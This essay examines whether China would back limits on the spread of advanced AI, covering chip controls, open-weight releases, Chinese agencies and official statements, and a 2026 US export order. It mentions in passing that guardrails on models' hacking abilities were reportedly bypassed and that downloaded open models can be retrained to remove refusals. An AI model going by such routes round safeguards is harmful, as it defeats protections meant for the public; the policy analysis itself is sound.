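# Would China Support Limits on the Spread of Advanced AI?

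## What AI non-proliferation means and who decides policy in China

AI non-proliferation means keeping dangerous AI capabilities, or the means of building them, from reaching more states or private groups. Any serious attempt would need China, because American and Chinese laboratories build and run the vast majority of the leading models, as Kyle Chan points out in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars. It is unclear whether Beijing would back such limits, because Chinese officials have sent signals in both directions. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced measures to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). Chinese companies also continue to publish models that anyone may download. But in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for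 a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A month later, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reported that two ministries had proposed new export controls on technologies including AI.

### What a policy withholds, and from whom

Most non-proliferation proposals start with chips. The processors that train and run advanced models are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, so a government can count them, license their sale and look for missing ones. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a computer file that a thief can copy. Research secrets, the methods behind a good model, take up even less space. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the algorithmic ideas used in two well-known models,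 Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of those ideas took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A policy can also leave a model on the market and withhold only particular abilities, such as help with engineering a pathogen or breaking into a power grid.

American controls have moved along this list, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts. From October 2022 Washington tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A later framework put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. In June 2026 the government restricted access to finished models, reportedly after someone bypassed the guardrails on their hacking abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic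 Complexities* identifies one of the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and describes the order as a bar on use by foreign nationals. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the affected models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July.

Policies also differ in whom they deny access to advanced AI. Some target non-state actors such as terrorists, criminal gangs and lone hackers, while others target states. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, wants to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities, not to constrain either country's own AI development. Zheng openly uses the term "non-proliferation" but wants it to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes". A more sceptical paper draws much the same line. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With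 China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, welcomes the 2024 understanding that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but judges Beijing far less likely to accept safety agreements that constrain China's AI development.

A government can therefore consistently favour one kind of non-proliferation and oppose another. Beijing could want to keep pathogen-designing models away from terrorists and still regard a chip embargo on China as a hostile act. It can also practise state-against-state non-proliferation itself, by keeping research know-how from rival countries. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), for example, cites reports that some employees of DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI start-up, had surrendered their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets.

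In practice, it is hard to restrict one group of recipients without also restricting the other. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, observes that models, talent and open-source tools cross borders and pass through private hands. A ban on publishing a model, meant to keep it from terrorists, also denies it to developers in poor countries who could never have trained one. Qi therefore wants cooperation to target specific high-risk uses and avoid broad limits on the spread of capability.

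### Open weights and online access

A developer can let other people use a model in two main ways. The first is to keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model as a service. Users type questions into a website or app, or connect a program through an API (an interface that lets software call the model directly), and receive only the answers. The developer can keep records, refuse requests, close accounts, or shut the model down altogether, as in June 2026.

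The developer can instead publish the weights. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) celebrate a recent example, the Chinese model Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and they call it the largest open-source model in the world by that measure. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove its refusals. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can take down the download page, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

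In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call published model weights "irreversibly proliferated", as they do a published recipe for a bioweapon. They argue that publishing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, since terrorists are much more likely to use them. If that's right, a country that publishes many of the strongest open models matters more to non-proliferation than one that is only good at espionage.

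Hardware requirements somewhat limit who can run a very large model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. A group without a data centre would have to rent one, and the owner might notice. Technical measures could also make weights less useful to people who steal or download them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for new dangerous tasks, along with better security, access for a limited set of users, and limits on open release. The first two still need to be developed, so a government deciding about a release today can't count on them.

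Chinese official media draw the same distinction between a service and the technology behind it. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explained in October that the proposed export controls would not cover overseas use through websites, apps and APIs, even if the underlying model is controlled. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which reports the explanation, Beijing is concerned about the transfer of the underlying technology and its deployment on servers abroad. Online access can still be harmful. Chan notes that a few hundred dollars buys the use of frontier models that outperform all but the best human programmers. But when a model is offered as a service, the developer still controls users' access to it.

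### Two proposals China might join

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose non-proliferation as part of a larger and much harsher plan. The plan relies on deterrence between great powers, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Non-proliferation is for "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, and it has three parts.

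Compute security treats advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed at their recorded locations. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks, and it could shut itself down in a country where it wasn't authorised to be.

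Information security covers weights and research ideas. It should stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders but need not stop the best intelligence services, because the three think security against a superpower is implausible. They write that at most US AI companies, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and that expelling them would hurt the companies more than it helped. They also propose an international agreement never to publish the weights of models above certain thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist.

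The last part, AI security, means safeguards in the models people can use, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that self-preservation could lead China to sign up. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms because nobody gained from seeing them in uncertain hands, and they suggest that if Washington begins to guard its chips like fissile material, Beijing may do the same. The argument is reasonable for terrorists but weaker for compute, because the chip controls are also meant to stop illegal shipments to China. Their example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China, so Beijing would be helping to police a system that also targets Chinese buyers. The virologist threshold doesn't have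 this problem, though it would bind Chinese companies that publish their models.

The other proposal is a treaty on chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls it the Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of that treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Belfield would set up an equivalent agency for AI, and only states that met its safeguards could import state-of-the-art AI chips in quantity.

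It would arrive in stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity and an entry in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. The next stage would add random audits and a chain of custody, so that somebody is always answerable for a missing chip. Later chips would have built-in features such as location checks, limits on how many can work together, or a co-processor that needs regular approval to keep running. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency's system only in the final stage.

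The leverage comes from the concentration of the chip industry. For many steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies exist worldwide, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good. Stockpiling chips doesn't help for long, because new generations quickly overtake old ones.

Belfield concedes that the agreement could encourage smuggling, that it would divide the world into states that may and states that may not, and that China could see it as antagonistic. On China, Belfield replies that existing US controls already cut the country off from advanced chips, while the agreement would at least offer a path back. The countries offering that path would be those where the most important companies are based: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield says the agreement needs only a small group of active members. China would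 start as an applicant, whereas the nuclear treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear-armed states. The offer also loses value as China's own chips improve, so the argument depends heavily on Belfield's 2024 estimate that self-sufficient supply chains were "years if not decades away".

### Who decides in Beijing

Chinese ministries write nearly all of the country's AI rules, but Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, stresses that real political power lies with the Communist Party. Sheehan also cautions that outside accounts of who holds that power, including the paper's own, are partly informed speculation. Below Xi, three men matter most on this issue. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the party commission above the internet regulator; Ding Xuexiang chairs the party's science and technology commission; and He Lifeng runs trade negotiations with Washington. Asia Society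 expects warnings about AI threats to reach the top quickly through Cai.

The foreign ministry represents China abroad. Its arms control department now coordinates AI affairs across the ministry, but its department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at the first intergovernmental AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024. The ministry can negotiate principles, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to make other agencies carry them out.

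The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has more direct power, since it runs export controls and can stop a technology from leaving the country. In sensitive cases it may have to defer to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which also coordinates AI policy across the government and leads the drive to spread AI through the economy. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued the October draft jointly with MOFCOM. Since 2023 it has housed the office of Ding's commission, so it advises the leadership on where the technology is heading. It does less of the domestic rule-making than it used to.

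Companies deal most with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Developers must register generative AI services with it and put their models through tests before release. For years, those tests mainly served political censorship. According to Sheehan, over roughly the past two years the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned their attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. In September 2025, two of those bodies issued a second version of their AI safety framework, which covers loss of human control and misuse for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework is leading to new technical standards.

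China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. It doesn't test models itself, though members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. It gives a platform to people who seem sincerely worried about catastrophe, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Singer and colleagues found credible claims that the government supports CnAISDA, but no clear relationship between the two. Sheehan later heard that it comes under the NDRC without being formally part of the government.

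According to Asia Society, Beijing has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. MOFCOM can license a transfer and the CAC can register a service, but a rule against publishing models above some level of danger needs an agency that can measure the danger and enforce its decision.

The balance of power among the agencies also shifts. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The science ministry led AI policy from 2017, the CAC took over during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, and the NDRC rose after ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 then restored confidence while the economy stayed weak, so the usual signals conflicted. Singer and Sheehan's table of key agencies, written that July, lists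 "TBD" for the new period.

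## The case that China would support limits

The case that China would support limits begins with the threats it will face whichever agency prevails in Beijing. Hackers, terrorists and people who engineer diseases can hurt China as badly as the United States. The Communist Party also dislikes powerful things it doesn't control. And since American and Chinese laboratories build most of the leading models, the two governments could keep the most dangerous abilities away from third parties if they worked together, but neither could do so alone. People who hold this view usually add that Chinese officials have been asking for similar limits for years. The argument from China's interests is fairly strong, but the official statements support it less than a quick reading suggests.

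### A threat to both countries

Kyle Chan makes the argument most directly in the Brookings collection. Hundreds or thousands of AI agents could simultaneously search a bank or power company for weaknesses, writing new attack code as they went. Biological design tools could help someone with little training make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly. Both kinds of attack could happen under any form of government.

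Chan argues for joint action because of what he calls "safety arbitrage". If American models refuse to help make a nerve agent and Chinese models don't, someone who wants to make one will use a Chinese model. So Chan wants the two countries to agree on guardrails for what models may answer about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. They would also exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. A hotline would help if a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack look like the other's work. Washington and Beijing have cooperated on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though Chan concedes that this cooperation was limited.

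Zheng Lefeng thinks an agreement between two countries would not be enough, because malicious users will move to whichever system has the weakest rules. Zheng's model is the nuclear regime, which made each government answerable for the companies and individuals on its territory. AI is too cheap and too commercial for the same controls on materials to work, so Zheng proposes that China and the United States agree on a few red lines and then take them to the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, is more doubtful about such limits, because biological laboratories and computers don't have the large, distinctive footprint of a nuclear plant, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

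Chinese scholars describe the danger in much the same way when writing for Chinese readers. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) collects six essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, prepared for a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, cites a test by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on reconstructing poliovirus. One of them was Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download.

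Another contributor, the law professor Li Qiang (not the premier of the same name), lists groups that use AI to split the country or to set parts of society against each other. That is closer to the party's worries than to Chan's. Li also counts companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as non-state actors, along with terrorists. An American negotiator who agreed to keep dangerous AI from "non-state actors" would probably mean a much narrower set of groups.

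The party's liking for control is well documented, but it's less clear whether this would lead Beijing to limit the spread of AI. In a pair of April 2024 commentaries in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Creemers concluded that risk management comes first for Beijing, particularly where the integrity of the regime is at stake, while Arcesati stressed that the same government sees AI as a key means of transforming the economy. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the fear that AI might escape human control as partly a fear that it might escape the party's control. Yet they judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. A government that prizes control at home will readily make companies register and filter their models, but it can do so and still let foreigners download them.

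### What officials have said

Chinese diplomats cite the Global AI Governance Initiative more often than any other text. Xi introduced it at a forum on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. The clause that matters most to the hopeful view calls on countries to work together against "the misuse and malicious use of AI technologies by terrorists, extreme forces" and international criminal gangs.

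The next paragraph gives reason to doubt that China would support limits. In it, the ministry says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The ministry opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and calls on the world to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms".

The first two of these demands fit the misuse clause well enough, because they concern the rights of countries, which terrorist groups don't have. A government could agree to equal rights for states and still refuse to sell a pathogen-design tool to an unknown buyer. The call for open-source release is harder to reconcile with the misuse clause, because terrorists can also get a model that is released to the public. The ministry doesn't address this conflict, but it does ask for tests based on risk levels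 and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, which may leave room for exceptions.

The more technical texts come from TC260, a standards committee under the internet regulator, the CAC. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's initiative, according to the framework's introduction. The second version followed on 15 September 2025, according to Lin (2025), *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily.

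The second version deals with weapons directly. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Its drafters feared that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" from AI systems that look up and combine documents. They proposed, among other things, that developers leave sensitive material about such weapons out of the training data, which would make it hard for a model to teach that material.

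It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the dangers of open-weight models. It warned that flaws in a widely used base model can spread to everything other developers build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". But it proposed only to assess more carefully how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The drafters didn't suggest withholding any models, even though they had described a release that can't be reversed and that criminals can exploit.

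The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer think it's mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week. A week later, at the United Nations, China promoted a different plan, for spreading AI through other countries' economies. If the framework was written for a domestic audience, its fears are more likely to be genuine, since China had little reason to feign them for foreigners, but it also doesn't commit China to anything abroad. Within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. The passages on weapons could also lead to standards that take effect.

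TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third version, came out in September 2026 and describes the risks more sharply than the earlier ones. It says that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that a developer can't send a fix to every copy. It also gives the spread of cyberattack ability its own heading, because attackers can now run complex operations by giving instructions in plain language. But the same list of risks includes export controls by "certain countries", which TC260 accuses of maliciously cutting the global AI supply chain, and the framework calls innovation and development the first priority.

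In a television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that the new version doesn't legally bind companies but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. The interviewer said that it sets red lines for downloading and using open models. Such rules restrict what a user may do with a model after downloading it. A Chinese company would probably obey them, but a terrorist abroad wouldn't.

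Two senior officials have raised similar themes at international meetings. One of them, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his speech from a video recording. "If we allow this reckless competition among countries to continue," he said, the world would see a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted all countries to discuss "robust rules" within the United Nations framework.

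Ding's warning is one of the strongest from anyone so senior, but it is about a race between states. In the quoted passage, he didn't mention terrorists or suggest that anyone should go without the technology. Rules that all countries discuss at the United Nations would also be very different from an agreement among a few suppliers, such as Belfield's chip treaty.

Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke at a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 24 September 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). According to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site that drew on a report by Turkey's state news agency, Ma warned of AI in the hands of "terrorist groups, extremist forces and transnational criminal networks" and asked for a joint international response. In the same speech, he called for a "non-discriminatory environment for technological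 development" and urged countries to oppose "unilateralism and protectionism". The 2023 initiative also combined a warning about terrorists with a complaint about technology barriers.

### What analysts infer from the record

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to be more systematic than most outside writers, who pick out the official statements that suit their argument. They read 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, line by line in the original languages. They labeled 430 relevant passages by the risk described or the kind of rule proposed, then graded the two countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people, which makes their findings a useful check on diplomatic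 speeches.

They found moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities in general and "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But China's commitment looked less settled on closer inspection. TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard for generative AI, then removed the passage from a later draft. A state-linked think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals, but it treated the topic as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography.

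That classification matters in practice because a content test checks whether the model gives a forbidden answer. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish needs to know whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search would. China could test content very thoroughly and still not know this.

In their first recommendation, Siddiqui and colleagues include proliferation to non-state actors as a topic for a subgroup within official talks, though they didn't formally rank the topics. They note that documents from both countries stress the need to prevent the theft of model weights. They infer that both governments would presumably fear theft by skilled hackers who don't work for a state, though they didn't find this fear stated in the documents.

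The evidence on theft is also weaker than it looks. Much of the Chinese evidence comes from industry, including a report by Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, on protecting its models. Companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights, unless they publish them. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak agreement on controls over inputs, meaning limits on the sale or use of data and computing power, even though most non-proliferation proposals start there. The American half of their comparison is partly out of date because it relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded.

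The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Its memo, first issued in July 2026 and updated on 13 October, lists 13 pieces of evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. They include Xi's July 2026 warning about loss of control and a 2023 briefing in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Several entries concern scientists, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

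The list is quite good evidence for MIRI's own purpose. It shows that senior people in China talk openly about losing control of AI, which would matter a great deal in negotiations over a halt. It is much less relevant to the spread of AI, because none of the 13 entries contains a proposal to keep models, chips or know-how from anyone. Yi's signature in support of a pause comes closest, but the pause would have slowed development everywhere without deciding who may have the AI that already exists.

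MIRI's memo also omits important terms from its quotation of the 2023 initiative. It uses an ellipsis to join a sentence on technologies for AI governance to one on an international institution. In the lines between them, China demands "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" and promises help for developing countries. China set out these terms in the same paragraph as its offer to discuss an institution.

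### Who proposes to withhold anything

Withholding a technology is harder for a government than condemning its misuse, because it means refusing many people who have done nothing wrong, including customers of the country's own companies. The ministry and Ma condemn misuse, and Ding calls for talks, but neither the initiative nor the two speeches endorse withholding AI. The foreign ministry's arms control department also lists AI separately from non-proliferation. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists seven documents from 2022 to 2025, under a different heading from "Non-proliferation Issues". This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the statements.

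A supporter of the hopeful view could fairly point out that documents of this kind are always general, and that none of them rules out keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. The texts therefore don't settle whether China would ever sign a strict agreement.

TC260's advice to leave weapons material out of training data comes closest to an exception. It limits what the model can do for any user, without restricting exports. It would offer some protection even in an open-weight model, at least until somebody retrained the model on the missing material. The only official body to have gone further is MOFCOM, which referred to proliferation when it drafted its export controls in October 2026.

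Scholars have been much bolder. In the Tsinghua collection by 鲁 and colleagues, Sun Chenghao proposes putting highly capable models and key equipment under multilateral export controls. Sun thinks the American rules that controlled advanced chips and model weights were mainly meant to win a technological competition, but sees some merit in them because they also made it harder for unidentified users to get powerful models. Sun would also adopt the American idea of clearing trusted buyers in advance, and would have cloud companies check the background of customers who train large models. On open weights, Sun thinks governments should start by holding their own companies responsible for models after release.

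Xiao Qian would base decisions about releasing a model on what it can do. Developers could publish models with general reasoning and programming skills, but would restrict any model with proven abilities in weapons of mass destruction or advanced deception. Before publishing weights, they would test what an untrained person could do with the model and bring in outside experts on biology or cybersecurity. They could also delay releasing the weights until safety research had caught up. Xiao sees the danger in the fast, uncontrolled spread of particular abilities rather than in openness itself, and also worries about a few technology giants holding all the strongest models.

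Lu Chuanying, another contributor, wants a binding convention with minimum standards for reviewing the safety of open models. Lu's precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and Lu's plan includes money to help countries comply.

These are real proposals to withhold technology, from people with some access to policymaking. The Tsinghua centre does commissioned research for the foreign and science ministries. The essays are in Chinese, so they weren't written only to please American partners in a dialogue. They show that a Chinese expert can publicly argue for non-proliferation, and even praise part of an American export control, within the limits of acceptable debate. They don't show that any ministry agrees, and the contributors don't all agree with each other, since Qi Haotian's essay in the same volume repeats his objection to broad limits on the spread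 of capability.

The English and Chinese versions of Zheng's essay differ on this point. In the English version, published by Brookings, the aim is to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities and to the "enabling inputs" behind them. The corresponding sentence in the Chinese version refers to restricting the most dangerous uses of AI, and that version adds that non-proliferation in the age of AI should not mean technology control in the traditional sense. The Chinese text is shorter overall, so the change may just be an editor's cut. Still, an American who read only the English version would think Zheng had offered rather more than the Chinese version does.

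## The case that China would refuse limits

People who expect China to refuse limits start with its opposition to technology controls. China is the main target of "technology control in the traditional sense," as Zheng's Chinese readers know, and Beijing objects to such controls at almost every opportunity. The American controls on advanced chips, in force since October 2022, are the closest thing that exists to an AI non-proliferation regime. Those who expect refusal also point to Xi's promises of access for developing countries and to what Chinese companies gain by publishing their models.

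### A regime aimed at China

Chinese resentment of US technology restrictions is older than the chip rules. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects four experts' essays on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of the four, Kristy Loke, writes that Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, and that within weeks Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, heard more complaints about export controls than about tariffs. The most frequent request he heard was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, followed by access to TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. These requests suggest that Chinese participants would come to any talks on AI wanting looser export controls, though conference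 conversations aren't negotiating positions.

Officials put it more harshly. In April 2026, China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In June, its spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and suppressing Chinese companies, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2026* (2026).

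An exchange in September shows how this can make a safety proposal fail. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that the slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese buyers so that America would stay ahead. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

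Even without resentment, Beijing would have a reason to object, because a rule that freezes access to a technology favours whoever already has the most of it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, compares the training compute of the biggest models of 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, used about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, or about 3% as much. Suppose governments had agreed at the end of 2025 that no additional company could train a model with more than 10^26 operations. xAI could have kept selling Grok 4 and using it for research. Alibaba could have increased its training compute almost sevenfold, but only to a fifth of what xAI had already used.

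The case that China would refuse is strongest for rules on who may buy chips or enter the field, such as Belfield's chip treaty. It is weaker for a rule that made everybody stop developing larger models, because the leader would have to stop first and the follower would gain time to catch up.

Chip rules would also affect an area where China is weak. Graylin heard that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind leading foreign chips, and that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia-class hardware, which they access through partners abroad. An international system that tracked chips, or made cloud companies check their customers, could cut off that access.

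None of this shows that Beijing would refuse to keep dangerous tools from criminals. Graylin and colleagues make this distinction themselves. Graylin doubts that proposals about AI escaping human control would get far with Chinese regulators, but thinks joint work against "bad actors in cyber, bio, and chemical domains" may be viable. MOFCOM doesn't reject export controls in principle. On 22 June it banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) items to ten American companies. MOFCOM (2026) said at a press conference that it did so partly to fulfil "international obligations such as non-proliferation".

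But MOFCOM also said it was responding to Washington's decision to add Chinese companies to a list of "Chinese military companies". It was openly retaliating while using the language of non-proliferation. Officials who do that will probably suspect other governments of doing the same. Graylin found that people who were otherwise willing to cooperate doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A deal limited to keeping advanced AI from criminals and terrorists would have to overcome that distrust, particularly if it relied on controlling chips.

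### The American order of June 2026

The chip controls deny China the means of making advanced AI, and in June 2026 Washington went further by restricting foreigners' use of it. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two families of models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any export or transfer, including to a foreign person anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models late that night, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

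China was part of the stated reason for the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos. Reuters, which obtained the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the legal basis was also new, because export law governs transfers of sensitive technology and Lutnick applied it to the mere use of a model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

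Chinese officials said very little about the order. The transcripts of the foreign ministry's first two briefings after it, on June 15 and 16, don't mention it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 15, 2026* and *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 16, 2026*). Lin did complain about export controls on June 17, but he was answering a question about the Entity List, Washington's blacklist of foreign companies. When the order ended, the state news agency Xinhua reported it without comment (*Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

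This is hard to interpret. Journalists may not have asked. Beijing may also have seen little point in attacking a power it might soon want for itself, since Reuters reported in early July that MOFCOM had met Chinese companies to discuss limits on their own most advanced models. Either way, the order is poor evidence that China officially opposes restrictions on finished models.

In *美国禁止出口最先进大模型，实质是一场“AI技术圈地运动”*, the Chinese newspaper columnist 杜 (2026) compared the American ban on exporting the most advanced AI models to the enclosure movement, in which landlords fenced off common land and lived on the proceeds. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order, while the Pentagon and other American agencies kept full use of the models. From this 杜 concluded that Washington wanted to keep the technology inside its borders rather than fix a security flaw. 杜 argued that other countries would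 be left with second-rate models and fall further behind, so they should all build their own.

The Trump administration withdrew the ban 18 days later, which makes the charge of permanent enclosure look weaker. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) also ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns, which 杜 treats as a pretext. Even so, a company or ministry that relies on a foreign model over the internet can lose access in an evening, whatever the reason.

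That lesson makes models that nobody can switch off more attractive. Within days, Gordon (2026) suggested in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order could greatly help open models, including those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. China has something to gain by not restricting access each time Washington does.

### What China has promised developing countries

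Chinese diplomats were making the case for access well before the order. In 2024 China backed a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, and that September it proposed an *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All*. Capacity-building means helping a country acquire the networks, skills and institutions it needs to use a technology. According to He (2026), in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, both texts give priority to connections and digital infrastructure, especially in the Global South, and to using AI across different industries. (China had already sponsored a UN resolution in 2021 on access to technology for peaceful uses.)

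The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in 2025. One of its principles is to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" (quoted in Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). Helping countries actually use AI goes beyond the equal rights described in the 2023 initiative, because a country can have a right to develop AI and still lack the chips, electricity and engineers to do so.

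China then created an organisation for this purpose, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the Shanghai conference opened. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and it invokes the principles of the UN Charter, according to Graylin and colleagues. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Chatham House adds Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal. Ten of the founders are African countries, according to He.

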